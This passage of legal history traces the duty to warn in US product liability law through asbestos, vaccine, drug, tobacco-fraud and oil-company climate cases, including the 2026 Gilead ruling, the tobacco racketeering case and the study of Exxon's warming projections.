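California decided the question for itself in the case of Carl Anderson, an electrician who worked at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near men installing and removing asbestos insulation. His lawyers argued that strict liability was meant to judge the product and not the maker's conduct, so asking what the maker could have known would bring negligence back in. They also argued that the companies that profit from a product should bear the cost of the injuries it causes, because the injured are powerless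 to protect themselves.

Justice Panelli's majority opinion in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) accepted that the knowledge requirement came from negligence law but thought it unavoidable. A jury can judge a badly designed ladder without considering its maker's conduct, but a warning passes on knowledge, so a maker cannot warn of a risk that nobody knows about. Without the requirement, the maker would have to pay for any injury from a product sold without a warning, and would in effect insure its customers. It could not buy insurance of its own at a sensible price, because no insurer can set a premium for an unknown hazard. Panelli also drew on an earlier California case about medicines, in which the court feared that companies would stop developing new products if later discoveries could make them liable for earlier sales.

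The court therefore limited strict liability for failure to warn to risks that were known or knowable, as most states already did. Anderson got a new trial, where he could argue failure to warn and the manufacturers could use the state-of-the-art defence.

Panelli gave an example of how strict liability still differed from negligence. Scientists generally think a product is dangerous, but the maker's own tests suggest otherwise and it decides not to warn users. Those facts might defeat a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim, because scientists knew of the danger and the user had a right to be told.

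Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the two claims often differed little in practice. He proposed that if a claimant could prove a company actually knew of a danger, the company should not be able to introduce evidence of what others knew at the time. Such evidence would be admissible only when the claimant argued that the company ought to have known. No other justice joined him, but the proposal has some force, because a company that finds a danger in its own laboratory and doesn't disclose it should not be excused by other people's ignorance of it.

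### How small a risk needs a warning?

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy man of 39, took a dose of Sabin oral polio vaccine, which contained live virus, at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and the disease left him paralysed from the waist down. Six months before the clinic, the Surgeon General had reported that this type of the vaccine appeared to cause fewer than one case of polio per million doses, mostly among adults, and had recommended that mass campaigns give it only to children.

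Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to matter. Judge Merrill, writing for the federal Ninth Circuit in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), rejected any purely statistical cut-off. A maker must weigh the severity and likelihood of the harm against the benefit. It must warn if this leaves a person or doctor with a real decision that could go either way, which Merrill called a "true choice".

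Merrill then compared the vaccine's risk with the risk of catching polio naturally, which the Surgeon General put at about 0.9 adults per million for the 1962 season. Davis therefore seemed to run about the same risk with the vaccine as without it. The comparison is rough because it sets one dose against one season, although a vaccine protects for longer, and uses an average for all ages, although the vaccine was riskier for adults. The conclusion still holds, because Davis had to show only that a sensible person could have hesitated, not that refusing the vaccine was the better choice. Merrill added that people accept risks more readily to cure a disease they have than to prevent one they may never catch.

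Even rarer harms can require a warning if the maker knows who is vulnerable. Merrill cited *Wright v. Carter Products*, a case about a deodorant that endangered only a tiny share of its users. In that case, another appeals court held that a maker might have to warn the few people it knew could not use the product without serious injury.

### Warning an expert instead of the user

Wyeth also argued in its defence that it had told the right people. Its salesman passed the Surgeon General's findings to the local medical society, which bought the vaccine and ran the clinics, and every bottle of 100 doses came with a leaflet quoting those findings.

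A manufacturer of prescription medicines usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, under what lawyers now call the learned intermediary rule. Merrill's reasons were that choosing a drug is a medical judgment that depends on the individual patient, and that manufacturers have difficulty reaching patients directly.

Neither reason applied in West Yellowstone. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave the vaccine to everyone who came, and nobody weighed the risk for each person. The pharmacist had not read the leaflet, and Davis never saw it. Wyeth knew that people were not getting the warning, because its salesman had helped organise the clinics and ordered posters urging the public to "KO Polio". The company could have mentioned the risk on those posters, or required the society to have each person sign a form. Judge Hamlin, dissenting, thought Wyeth had done its part once the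 society knew the facts and chose to go ahead. The majority answered that the society had no more right than Wyeth to make the choice for Davis. The court sent the case back for a new trial, at which a jury would also have to decide whether the vaccine had caused his polio.

The sophisticated user rule, by contrast, applies when the user is the expert. In the California Supreme Court's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician sued over a noxious gas that can form during repairs. The court adopted the rule and found for the manufacturer because people with his training should have known of the danger, whether or not he did. The rule would not have barred Borel's claim. Although he had worked with insulation for thirty-three years, he had no training in what asbestos does to the lungs, and the manufacturers had provided none.

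A maker that controls the warning can also owe a duty to people who never used its product. Federal law requires manufacturers of generic drugs to copy the brand-name label. In *T.H. v. Novartis*, California's Supreme Court held that the brand-name company owes a duty to warn patients who take the generic version, because only that company can add a new danger to the label. This duty adds little burden, because the company meets it by keeping its own label accurate.

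### A safer drug that the maker held back

A warning helps users only if they have an alternative, even if that is just going without the product. Thousands of HIV patients argued that Gilead Sciences had denied them a better alternative. Its drug TDF, which American regulators approved in 2001, could damage the kidneys and bones. Gilead was also studying a related drug, TAF. In a two-week trial, it gave TAF to 20 people and TDF to 10 others. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

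Word & Brown's *California's Highest Court Rules For Gilead In 'Duty To Innovate' Case* (2026) puts the number of patients at about 24,000. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective, but alleged that Gilead knew TAF was just as effective and less toxic, and delayed it to protect sales of the older drug. Gilead denied knowing that TAF was safer, and said that a clearly better drug would have attracted new patients and earned the company an extra $1 billion.

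A California appeal court let the negligence claim go ahead in 2024, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to one on 3 August 2026 and ended the case. Justice Groban's majority opinion in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) held that a drug company owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to sell one that may be safer.

Groban reasoned that Gilead could not have foreseen in 2004 that stopping work on TAF would injure anyone. A two-week trial with 30 people cannot establish that one drug is safer than another. Only about a third of drugs in mid-stage trials go on to large ones, and at most 30 per cent of those get any further. Even if TAF had succeeded, regulators might have refused it and doctors might have gone on prescribing TDF, as some still do. He also worried that if promising early results obliged companies to spend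 years on further trials, some would avoid running the early studies at all. Gilead had expected the further trials and other steps to market to cost about $100 million.

Justice Evans, the lone dissenter, thought a jury should decide what Gilead knew. Juries already settle questions just as technical, such as whether a company's asbestos caused a worker's illness. She also doubted that a company learns much about its own drug from regulatory approval, since regulators rely on data the company gives them. Her strongest objection was that the ruling seemed to protect a company even after large trials had shown that the new drug was safer. The majority opinion is ambiguous on this point, because Groban's introduction describes a drug that has not yet had large-scale trials, but his final statement of the rule has no such limit.

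The court expressed "substantial doubt" that a maker can ever be negligent over a product without a defect, though only Chief Justice Guerrero would have ruled out such claims. The court did not decide the question for other industries, but Groban warned that the patients' theory could make a car company liable for not offering automatic emergency braking sooner.

Patients can still use a company's knowledge of a safer alternative against it in other claims. Groban confirmed that they may argue that the drug they took was negligently designed because a better design was available, and that in appropriate cases they may sue for fraud if the company withheld important information. The ruling also does not change the duty to warn of a drug's own side effects, so Gilead had to warn doctors about the known risks of TDF whether or not it ever sold TAF.

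## Tobacco since 1953: from failure to warn to fraud by concealment

From 1966, Congress required every packet of cigarettes sold in the United States to carry a health warning. The warning came to protect cigarette makers from many failure-to-warn claims of the kind that asbestos workers were winning. It did not protect companies that lied, so lawyers gradually shifted from arguing that the packets left out risks to arguing that the companies had told the public things they knew were false.

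### The Frank Statement

In 1953, as newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the presidents of five American tobacco companies met to plan a joint response and hired a public relations firm. According to *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in the federal government's later case against the industry, they agreed that no company would advertise its cigarettes as safer than a rival's or suggest that a filter made one brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

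On 4 January 1954 the industry published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* as a full-page advertisement. *TIRC Announced*, a note in the University of California's tobacco archive, counts 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors and more than 400 newspapers that ran it. The sponsors wrote that the authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that nobody had proved that smoking caused it. In the text that PBS reprints, they called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They pledged to pay for research into smoking and health, and set up a joint body to do this, later called the Council for Tobacco Research.

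The companies made their promise voluntarily, but lawyers later argued that it created a duty. Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who undertakes to protect another person must use reasonable care. If he does not, he is liable for physical harm when his carelessness increased the danger or when the other person relied on him. Minnesota pleaded a claim of this kind when it sued the industry in 1994. An individual smoker would have difficulty proving that she relied on a newspaper advertisement from 1954, or that it left her worse off than no promise at all.

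The promise was more useful as evidence of fraud. If a company promises to investigate a danger and then hides what it finds, customers may reasonably take its silence to mean it found nothing.

### What the companies knew

The claim that nobody had proved the link was at least arguable in January 1954. A year earlier Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the published research for the company and concluded that clinical studies "tend to confirm" a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer, which is weaker than proof. But the industry kept saying the link was unproven for more than forty years, even as its own people stopped believing it.

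| Subject | Inside the industry | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | In 1958 visiting British scientists found that all but one of the people they met in and around the American industry believed smoking causes it | The link remained an "open question" |
| Pregnancy | In 1969 Philip Morris's head of research gave its president information about the risks | In 1971 the president denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies |
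| Low-tar cigarettes | A British American Tobacco memo of 1978 acknowledged that most habitual smokers compensate, and so take in more tar | Companies sold the brands as "health reassurance" |
| Second-hand smoke | In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist found "little to criticize" in a paper reporting damage to non-smokers' airways | The Tobacco Institute, a trade body, published a booklet denying that anyone had shown a hazard |

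The best-known internal document is a memo about nicotine that Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote on 17 July 1963. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes it as an assessment of the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, written before the report appeared. Yeaman wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling "an addictive drug". He also argued, in a passage reproduced in PBS's *Act I, Scene 2*, that the industry must either disprove that smoking causes disease or find the carcinogens and show that it could remove them.

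The Surgeon General's committee had asked the companies for any information that might be relevant to its work. They did not share what they knew about nicotine, and the 1964 report hardly mentioned it. The Surgeon General did not issue a report on nicotine addiction until 1988.

In 1963 the company had only kept quiet, but in 1994 the heads of the tobacco companies, including Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, told a congressional committee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* prints their answers beside Yeaman's memo. Yeaman wrote the memo three decades before Sandefur testified, so it does not prove that Sandefur disbelieved his own answer. Courts later had to decide how much a company's files can prove about the person who speaks for it.

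### Why the early suits failed

Smokers began suing the tobacco industry in the 1950s, but into the 1990s it had paid them nothing. The fullest account of how it avoided paying is *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999), by members of the legal team that represented Minnesota against the industry.

In the first group of cases, the companies disputed that smoking had caused the claimant's cancer and argued that they could not have foreseen the risk. The family of a Mr Lartigue took R.J. Reynolds to trial in 1960 and lost. The judge thought the jury had considered only whether smoking caused his cancer. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in 1963, ten years before it decided *Borel*, and wrote that a manufacturer is not an insurer "against the unknowable".

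Ciresi and colleagues believe that the companies' files would surely have changed that verdict. The files would have badly damaged the argument that the risk was unforeseeable, since Teague had written his survey seven years before the trial. It is less clear that the plaintiff would have won, because Teague was summarising other people's studies of groups of smokers, and the jury apparently doubted that smoking had caused this one man's illness. Still, jurors who learned that the industry's own scientists accepted the general link might have trusted its witnesses less. David Hardy, a longtime tobacco industry lawyer, warned Brown & Williamson in 1970 that the effect of such admissions on a judge and jury "would undoubtedly be devastating".

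The second group of cases began in the 1980s, when cigarette packets had carried warnings for years. The companies now relied on the rule on obvious dangers, arguing that everyone knew smoking was dangerous and that smokers had freely chosen to take the risk. They told juries this while still publicly disputing that smoking was dangerous.

The tobacco companies also made the lawsuits too expensive to pursue. They resisted every request for documents until a court ordered them to comply, obtained confidentiality orders that stopped one claimant's lawyer from sharing documents with the next, and questioned unimportant witnesses all over the country. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company had won by making its opponent spend all of his money, not by spending all of its own.

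### *Cipollone*: what the warning label preempted

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the following year. The companies' most important defence was preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

The warning on the packet was a compromise. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, issued a rule requiring a warning on packets and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress passed an Act that instead required a milder warning, on packets only, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The Act barred authorities from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on packets, or any such statement in advertisements. A 1969 Act strengthened the wording to "is dangerous" and widened the ban on state law, so that states could impose no "requirement or prohibition based on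 smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

These words leave open whether a jury's award of damages counts as a requirement. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that it did not under the 1965 Act, because that Act was aimed at rules dictating particular statements. Justice Stevens, writing for only four justices on the 1969 Act, concluded that an award could be a requirement, because the prospect of paying damages is a powerful way to govern conduct. He then asked whether the duty behind each claim was a requirement or prohibition of the kind Congress had banned.

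| Claim about conduct after the 1969 Act | Duty behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | To warn | Preempted |
| Advertising undermined the official warning | Not to play down the danger | Preempted |
| The company tested or researched carelessly | To take care outside advertising | Survived |
| The company broke a promise in its advertising (express warranty) | To keep its own promise | Survived |
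| The company made false statements of fact | Not to deceive | Survived |
| The company hid facts that it had to disclose by other means, for example to an agency | To disclose outside advertising | Survived |
| The companies conspired to mislead the public | Not to conspire to commit fraud | Survived |

Stevens gave two main reasons for sparing fraud claims. The duty not to deceive applies to every seller of every product, so it is not "based on smoking and health". It also does not threaten the uniformity that Congress wanted, because a ban on false statements sets the same standard in every state, while required warnings might differ from state to state. He reasoned that a company that makes a promise imposes the obligation on itself. If a cigarette maker advertised that it would pay the medical bills of any smoker who developed emphysema, state law would only be enforcing that promise.

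Five justices thought this distinction unsound but disagreed about how to correct it. Justice Blackmun, joined by two others, would have let every claim proceed. He pointed out that failure to warn could be described as broadly as fraud, as a breach of the general duty to tell consumers about known risks. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, would have barred every claim, because he thought a fraud claim about smoking and health was plainly based on smoking and health. Stevens admitted that both positions had "some conceptual attraction" but said he was trying to understand Congress, not to achieve theoretical elegance. His answers prevailed because Scalia's side agreed that the 1969 Act preempted the warning claims, making six votes, and Blackmun's side agreed that the fraud claims survived, making seven.

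The objection has some logical force, but Stevens's distinction makes practical sense. A company can obey a federal label law and still tell the truth, but it cannot know in advance which extra warning a jury in some state will demand. If Congress preempted state law on AI, much would depend on similar details of wording.

By then, the jury in *Cipollone* had already rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy. It found that Liggett had failed to warn and had broken promises in its advertising before 1966, and awarded Rose Cipollone's husband $400,000 for the broken promises. It gave her estate nothing because it held her 80 per cent responsible for her illness. The family dropped the case later in 1992. Fraud was now a smoker's best claim over the companies' more recent conduct, but proving it required evidence of what the companies had privately believed.

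### How the documents came out

Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, stole the first large collection of industry documents by copying the company's papers. According to Frontline, two lawyers, Dick Scruggs and Mississippi's attorney general Mike Moore, passed them to Congress. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, also received a set from a sender who used the name "Mr. Butts". He and his colleagues analysed the papers in *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, published in a medical journal in 1995, and found a sophisticated legal and public relations strategy for avoiding liability.

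The rest came through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The main obstacle was attorney-client privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential requests for legal advice and the lawyer's answers, so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers. Sending a laboratory report to the legal department does not make it privileged, but the tobacco companies had gone further and put lawyers in charge of some of the research.

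Frontline's *Plantiff v. Liggett Group* reprints parts of Judge Lee Sarokin's 1992 opinion in *Haines v. Liggett Group*. According to the opinion, the Council for Tobacco Research ran "special projects" alongside its advertised programme, and industry lawyers helped to choose and direct them. At a 1981 meeting of company lawyers, one participant recalled that proposed projects the Council's scientific director liked became special projects of the Council, while those he didn't like became lawyers' projects. The same man said they had wanted to protect one researcher's work under the lawyers because "We did not want it out in the open".

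Attorney-client privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud, but it still covers those in which a client asks a lawyer to defend him over a past fraud. The other side must offer enough evidence to support a finding that a fraud took place and that the communications furthered it. The judge may then read the disputed documents in private.

The companies argued that the lawyers' projects were ordinary preparation for lawsuits and had nothing to do with the Council's independent research. Defendants can legitimately pay for studies and recruit expert witnesses, but this arrangement was suspect because the industry had promised the public in 1954 that independent scientists would investigate smoking. Sarokin saw evidence that its lawyers were diverting awkward research into their own projects, where nobody could demand to see it. He ordered the companies to hand over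 the documents.

An appeals court reversed the ruling the same year, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc., et al* records. Sarokin had relied on material that the magistrate who first decided the question had not seen, and he had not given the companies a proper chance to respond. The court also removed him from the case because his opinion, which had called the industry "the king of concealment and disinformation", made him appear biased. The court did not reject the argument that the exception could apply to the lawyers' research.

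Minnesota succeeded with the same argument. The state and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued in 1994 and built their case on documents, eventually obtaining about 35 million pages. In 1997 the companies were still withholding some 150,000 documents as privileged. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick then ruled that Minnesota had made the threshold showing of a possible crime or fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* reports that he cautioned he had not found that one had occurred.

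On 7 March 1998 Fitzpatrick ordered the release of 39,000 documents after a court-appointed official had reviewed the privilege claims by category. A state appeal court upheld the order. Robert Weber, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, objected in the Los Angeles Times article *Court Orders Release of Industry Documents* that neither the judges nor the official had looked at the documents for which the companies claimed privilege. His objection has merit, because reviewing claims by category can expose proper requests for legal advice along with improper ones. But reading every page would have rewarded the companies for claiming privilege over so many documents.

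On 6 April the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. McCallum (1998), in *DOC RELEASE...State's attorneys get doctors 3 years later*, reported that the companies delivered more than a hundred boxes of documents that afternoon. One was a 1969 memo to R.J. Reynolds's legal department, in which the company's research director offered to remove research reports from the files if its defence in lawsuits required it. The Associated Press added that nothing in court that day suggested anyone had removed them.

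The case settled on 8 May 1998, just before it went to the jury. Minnesota was to receive about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. Together, that was more than three times the $1.77 billion they had sued for.

### The Master Settlement of 1998

Minnesota was one of many states that sued in the 1990s to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The states had a great advantage over Rose Cipollone, because the cigarette makers could not argue to a jury that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately, for about $40 billion in all. The other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette makers in November 1998.

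The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and to keep paying every year after that for as long as they sell cigarettes. The amounts change with inflation and the number of cigarettes sold. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and advertising aimed at young people. They paid for a national foundation to discourage smoking, closed the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, and put the documents from the state lawsuits online. In return, the states gave up their claims for past and future health costs.

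Under the agreement, individual smokers kept their right to sue, and the companies admitted no wrongdoing. Because the agreement was a contract, it left open whether a manufacturer owes a state anything for the cost of treating the manufacturer's customers. The payments depend on continued sales, which gives the states a financial interest in the survival of the companies they sued.

### *United States v. Philip Morris*: fraud as racketeering

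The federal government sued the industry in September 1999. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed the government's claims for medical costs in 2000. She allowed its claim that the industry had violated the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 statute aimed at organised crime.

RICO forbids people or companies to conduct the affairs of an "enterprise" through a pattern of racketeering. The enterprise may be an informal group, and here it was the cigarette makers, their trade bodies and the people who worked for them. Racketeering includes using the post or telecommunications to further a scheme to defraud. Each mailing is a separate offence, even if the letter contains nothing false, and two offences can make a pattern. Kessler's opinion lists 108 offences, including sending press releases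 that denied smoking is addictive and letters that arranged payment for the special projects.

Under this theory, the government had to show that the companies' false statements were material, meaning that they concerned something a reasonable buyer would think important. It did not have to prove that anyone had believed the companies and fallen ill as a result, which is where so many smokers' cases had failed. The companies replied that everybody already knew smoking was harmful, so nobody would have believed their denials. The D.C. Circuit held that this was irrelevant, because a fact can matter to a buyer whether or not she believes what the seller says about it.

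After a nine-month trial without a jury, Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers. She found that they had:

- falsely denied that smoking causes disease;
- falsely denied that nicotine and smoking are addictive;
- falsely denied that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to keep people addicted;
- falsely presented "light" and low-tar cigarettes as less harmful;
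- falsely denied that they marketed to young people;
- falsely denied that second-hand smoke causes disease;
- suppressed documents and research, to keep the public from learning the truth and to limit their liability.

Six of these findings concern things the companies said, and the last concerns information they suppressed, with evidence that included employees and lawyers destroying documents. In 2004, during the lawsuit, Kessler barred eleven Philip Morris executives and officers from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million because they had violated her order to preserve evidence. The government lost on one theory, that the companies had deliberately chosen not to use or sell feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

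The appeal court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. The hardest issue was intent, because the judges doubted that a company's intention to deceive could be established by combining what different employees knew. They required that someone who made or approved the statement had the necessary state of mind, but allowed a court to infer it. If a company's research repeatedly shows that smoking is addictive, its memos acknowledge this, and its chief executive then publicly denies it, a court may conclude that he knew the denial was false, even without proof that he read the memos. Reckless disregard for the truth is also enough. The inference was easy here because the research was central to the business and the speakers were chief executives and heads of research. It would be weaker for a press officer repeating a company statement about an obscure test.

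The companies also argued that scientists had reached no consensus on second-hand smoke before 1986. In California, that would be a serious defence to a strict liability claim for failure to warn, but the court held that it was no defence to fraud, which depends on what the speaker knew. In 1981, for example, after an independent study linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer, the Tobacco Institute advertised that the study contained a statistical error. Industry consultants told the Institute and two of the companies that there was no such error and that the Institute knew it.

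Some of the statements were partly true, but the court treated half-truths as fraud when the speaker means them to mislead. The industry claimed that "light" described only the tar rating from a standard machine test. Smokers who switch to low-tar cigarettes unconsciously puff harder and more often to get their usual nicotine, and for some time the companies understood this better than regulators did. The court also found that the label was not literally accurate, since some companies' "lights" had more tar than regular cigarettes they sold under another brand.

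### Why the companies kept their profits

The government wanted the companies to give up $280 billion of past profits, but in 2005, while the trial was under way, the D.C. Circuit ruled that RICO did not allow this. In a government civil case under RICO, a court may issue orders to "prevent and restrain" violations, and the judges read those words as covering only future violations. An order to hand over past profits is measured by past conduct and applies whether or not the defendant is likely to offend again. By suing for racketeering, the government avoided having to prove that any smoker was injured, but it also won no money.

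The remaining order required the companies to stop the deception and publish corrective statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, low-tar cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine, and second-hand smoke. The appeal court accepted the statements as a way to prevent future fraud, because a company finds it harder to mislead customers while it is telling them the truth. The wording had to serve the same purpose, so in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015) the D.C. Circuit refused to make the companies announce that they had "deliberately deceived the American public", which concerned past conduct. It approved a revised text in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2017).

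The statements began to appear in newspapers and on television in 2017. Signs in shops took longer because the 2009 ruling held that Kessler had ignored the retailers' interests. The final order covered about 200,000 shops, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements*. The signs were up from 1 October 2023, 17 years after Kessler's 2006 order, until 30 June 2025, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*.

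These orders did not apply to Liggett. It had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put disclosures on its packets, and helped the governments that were suing the other companies. Kessler found that it had left the conspiracy and was unlikely to commit further violations.

### *Engle*: silence or a statement?

Florida smokers used one jury's findings against tobacco companies in thousands of cases. Howard Engle, a Miami Beach doctor, and other smokers sued in 1994 on behalf of Floridians whose addiction to cigarettes had made them ill. A jury found against the companies in 1999 and awarded $145 billion in punitive damages the next year. In *Engle v. Liggett Group* (2006), the Florida Supreme Court threw out the award. It also ruled that the case could not continue as a class action, because each smoker's addiction, illness and share of the blame were different. But it kept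 the jury's findings about the companies and gave former class members a year to file their own lawsuits.

The preserved findings include that nicotine is addictive and that smoking causes a list of diseases. They also establish that the companies sold defective cigarettes, were negligent, concealed material facts about health and addiction, and agreed with each other to conceal them. A smoker who belonged to the class does not have to prove any of this again, but she must prove that addiction to cigarettes caused her disease, that the conduct behind each claim harmed her, and how much she lost.

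The companies objected that the findings were too vague to use in this way. The first jury never specified which facts they had hidden or which cigarettes were defective and how, so they argued that a later jury could not tell whether the misconduct was connected to the smoker whose case it was hearing. The Florida Supreme Court rejected the objection in 2013, reasoning that the first trial had concerned conduct that affected every member of the class.

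The objection had more success against the fraud claims. In *Prentice v. R.J. Reynolds* (2022), the same court held that a smoker who sues for fraudulent concealment must prove that she relied on a statement that hid or left out the truth about smoking. The statement must come from the company or, for a conspiracy claim, may come from another member of the conspiracy. She cannot win by proving only that the companies kept quiet and that she would have stopped smoking if they had spoken. A smoker who was reassured by an advertisement for filters may therefore win on fraud, but one who remembers no statement has to rely on negligence or strict liability.

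## Oil companies and climate change, 1977 to 2026: can a warning be owed to everyone?

Since about 2017, American states, cities and counties have sued oil companies using an argument borrowed from the tobacco cases, that the companies knew their product would do great damage and told the public otherwise. *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (Climate Solutions News, 2026) reports that more than two dozen of these suits were pending in September 2026 and none had reached trial. Smokers had bought the cigarettes that made them ill, whereas a county that sues over a flood or a heatwave is claiming for the effects of fuel that people burned all over the world.

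### What Exxon's scientists projected

In July 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs, taken from an outside climate scientist, showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. By 1982 Exxon had its own projection, in a briefing it marked proprietary and circulated widely among its managers.

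Journalists uncovered many of Exxon's internal climate documents in 2015, and for some years people mainly studied what the texts said. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked the numerical forecasts. They collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications that company scientists wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014. Seven of the internal documents and five of the publications forecast future temperatures for a stated rise in carbon dioxide or other warming influences. Some gave high and low scenarios, so the twelve contained 16 projections. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

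The researchers digitised each graph and compared the forecast with the temperatures later recorded, up to 2019. They compared warming per decade, and also warming relative to the change in radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. The second measure allows for the possibility that a model is right about the climate but wrong about how much fuel people will burn. A projection passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero.

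Ten of the 16 projections were accurate on warming per decade, and 12 were accurate on the second measure. If scenarios from the same graph count as one forecast, 10 of 12 were accurate on the first measure and 9 on the second. The accurate share is therefore between 63 and 83 per cent, depending on the method. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Eighteen academic and government models published between 1970 and 2007 averaged 0.19°C per decade.

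The pass rate is a slightly odd measure, because a forecast with wide error bars passes more easily than one with none. Exxon's 1982 projection narrowly failed although it followed the real temperatures closely. Supran and his colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change in temperature. The 1982 projection scored 82 per cent on warming per decade. The average for all 16 projections was 67 per cent, against 69 per cent for the independent models. The 1977 projection did worst, predicting too much warming and scoring below zero on the second measure. The evidence that Exxon could forecast global warming accurately is therefore much stronger for the early 1980s than for 1977.

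In court, what the company believed at the time matters more than whether its forecasts proved accurate, since a forecast can be right by luck. Two other findings are more useful to a claimant. The scientists' margins of error ruled out the possibility that fossil fuels would cause no warming. The scientists also estimated, in eleven documents from 1979 to 1985, when the human effect would become detectable, and their middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, announced that scientists had detected it.

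### What Exxon told the public and its investors

According to a 1988 internal memo, Exxon's position was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on unproven models "or, more often, sheer speculation". The next year a company report under his name stated that scientists could not confirm that burning fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to show how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, although Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

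Some of these statements are better evidence of fraud than others. "Sheer speculation" is an opinion about models that someone could hold honestly. The statement about what science could confirm is closer to a claim of fact, and it came five years after the IPCC had announced the opposite. But a claimant who followed the tobacco racketeering ruling would have to connect the company's knowledge to the person who spoke. The internal memos in the sample date from 1977 to 1985, and a court might hesitate to assume that Tillerson had them in mind thirty years later.

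When the study appeared, an Exxon spokesman replied that people who talk about how "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The company has also complained that critics recast its internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. A better point in its favour is that five of the twelve documents were published papers, including the 1985 one that scored highest of the twelve, and companies that want to keep a danger secret do not usually publish forecasts of it. Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, also disclose in the paper that they had given expert help in some of the lawsuits.

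New York's attorney general took Exxon to trial in 2019 over what it had told investors. The state alleged that Exxon had assured shareholders it was planning projects around a high future cost of carbon regulation, while using lower figures internally. In *People v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*, Justice Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury and found that the state had not proved any misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. The state lost even though New York's securities statute does not require proof of intent, or proof that anyone relied on the statement. But Ostrager stressed that he was deciding a securities case and was not absolving Exxon of responsibility for climate change. He did not have to decide whether Exxon had misled the public about the science.

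### Suing over the marketing

A local government that sues directly over emissions faces an obstacle in federal law. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act, which has the EPA regulate air pollution, had displaced the federal common law that states had used to sue power companies over greenhouse gases. The newer suits therefore rely on state law and allege deceptive marketing and failure to warn. On this theory, emissions are only how the deception caused harm.

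Honolulu and its water board sued a group of oil and gas producers in 2020 for public and private nuisance, trespass, and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The trial judge refused the companies' request to dismiss the case, and Chief Justice Recktenwald's opinion in *City and County of Honolulu v. Sunoco* (2023) upheld that decision. The city still has to prove the surviving claims, which the Climate Litigation Database summarises as concerning "allegedly deceptive marketing and failure to warn" of what the products would do to the climate.

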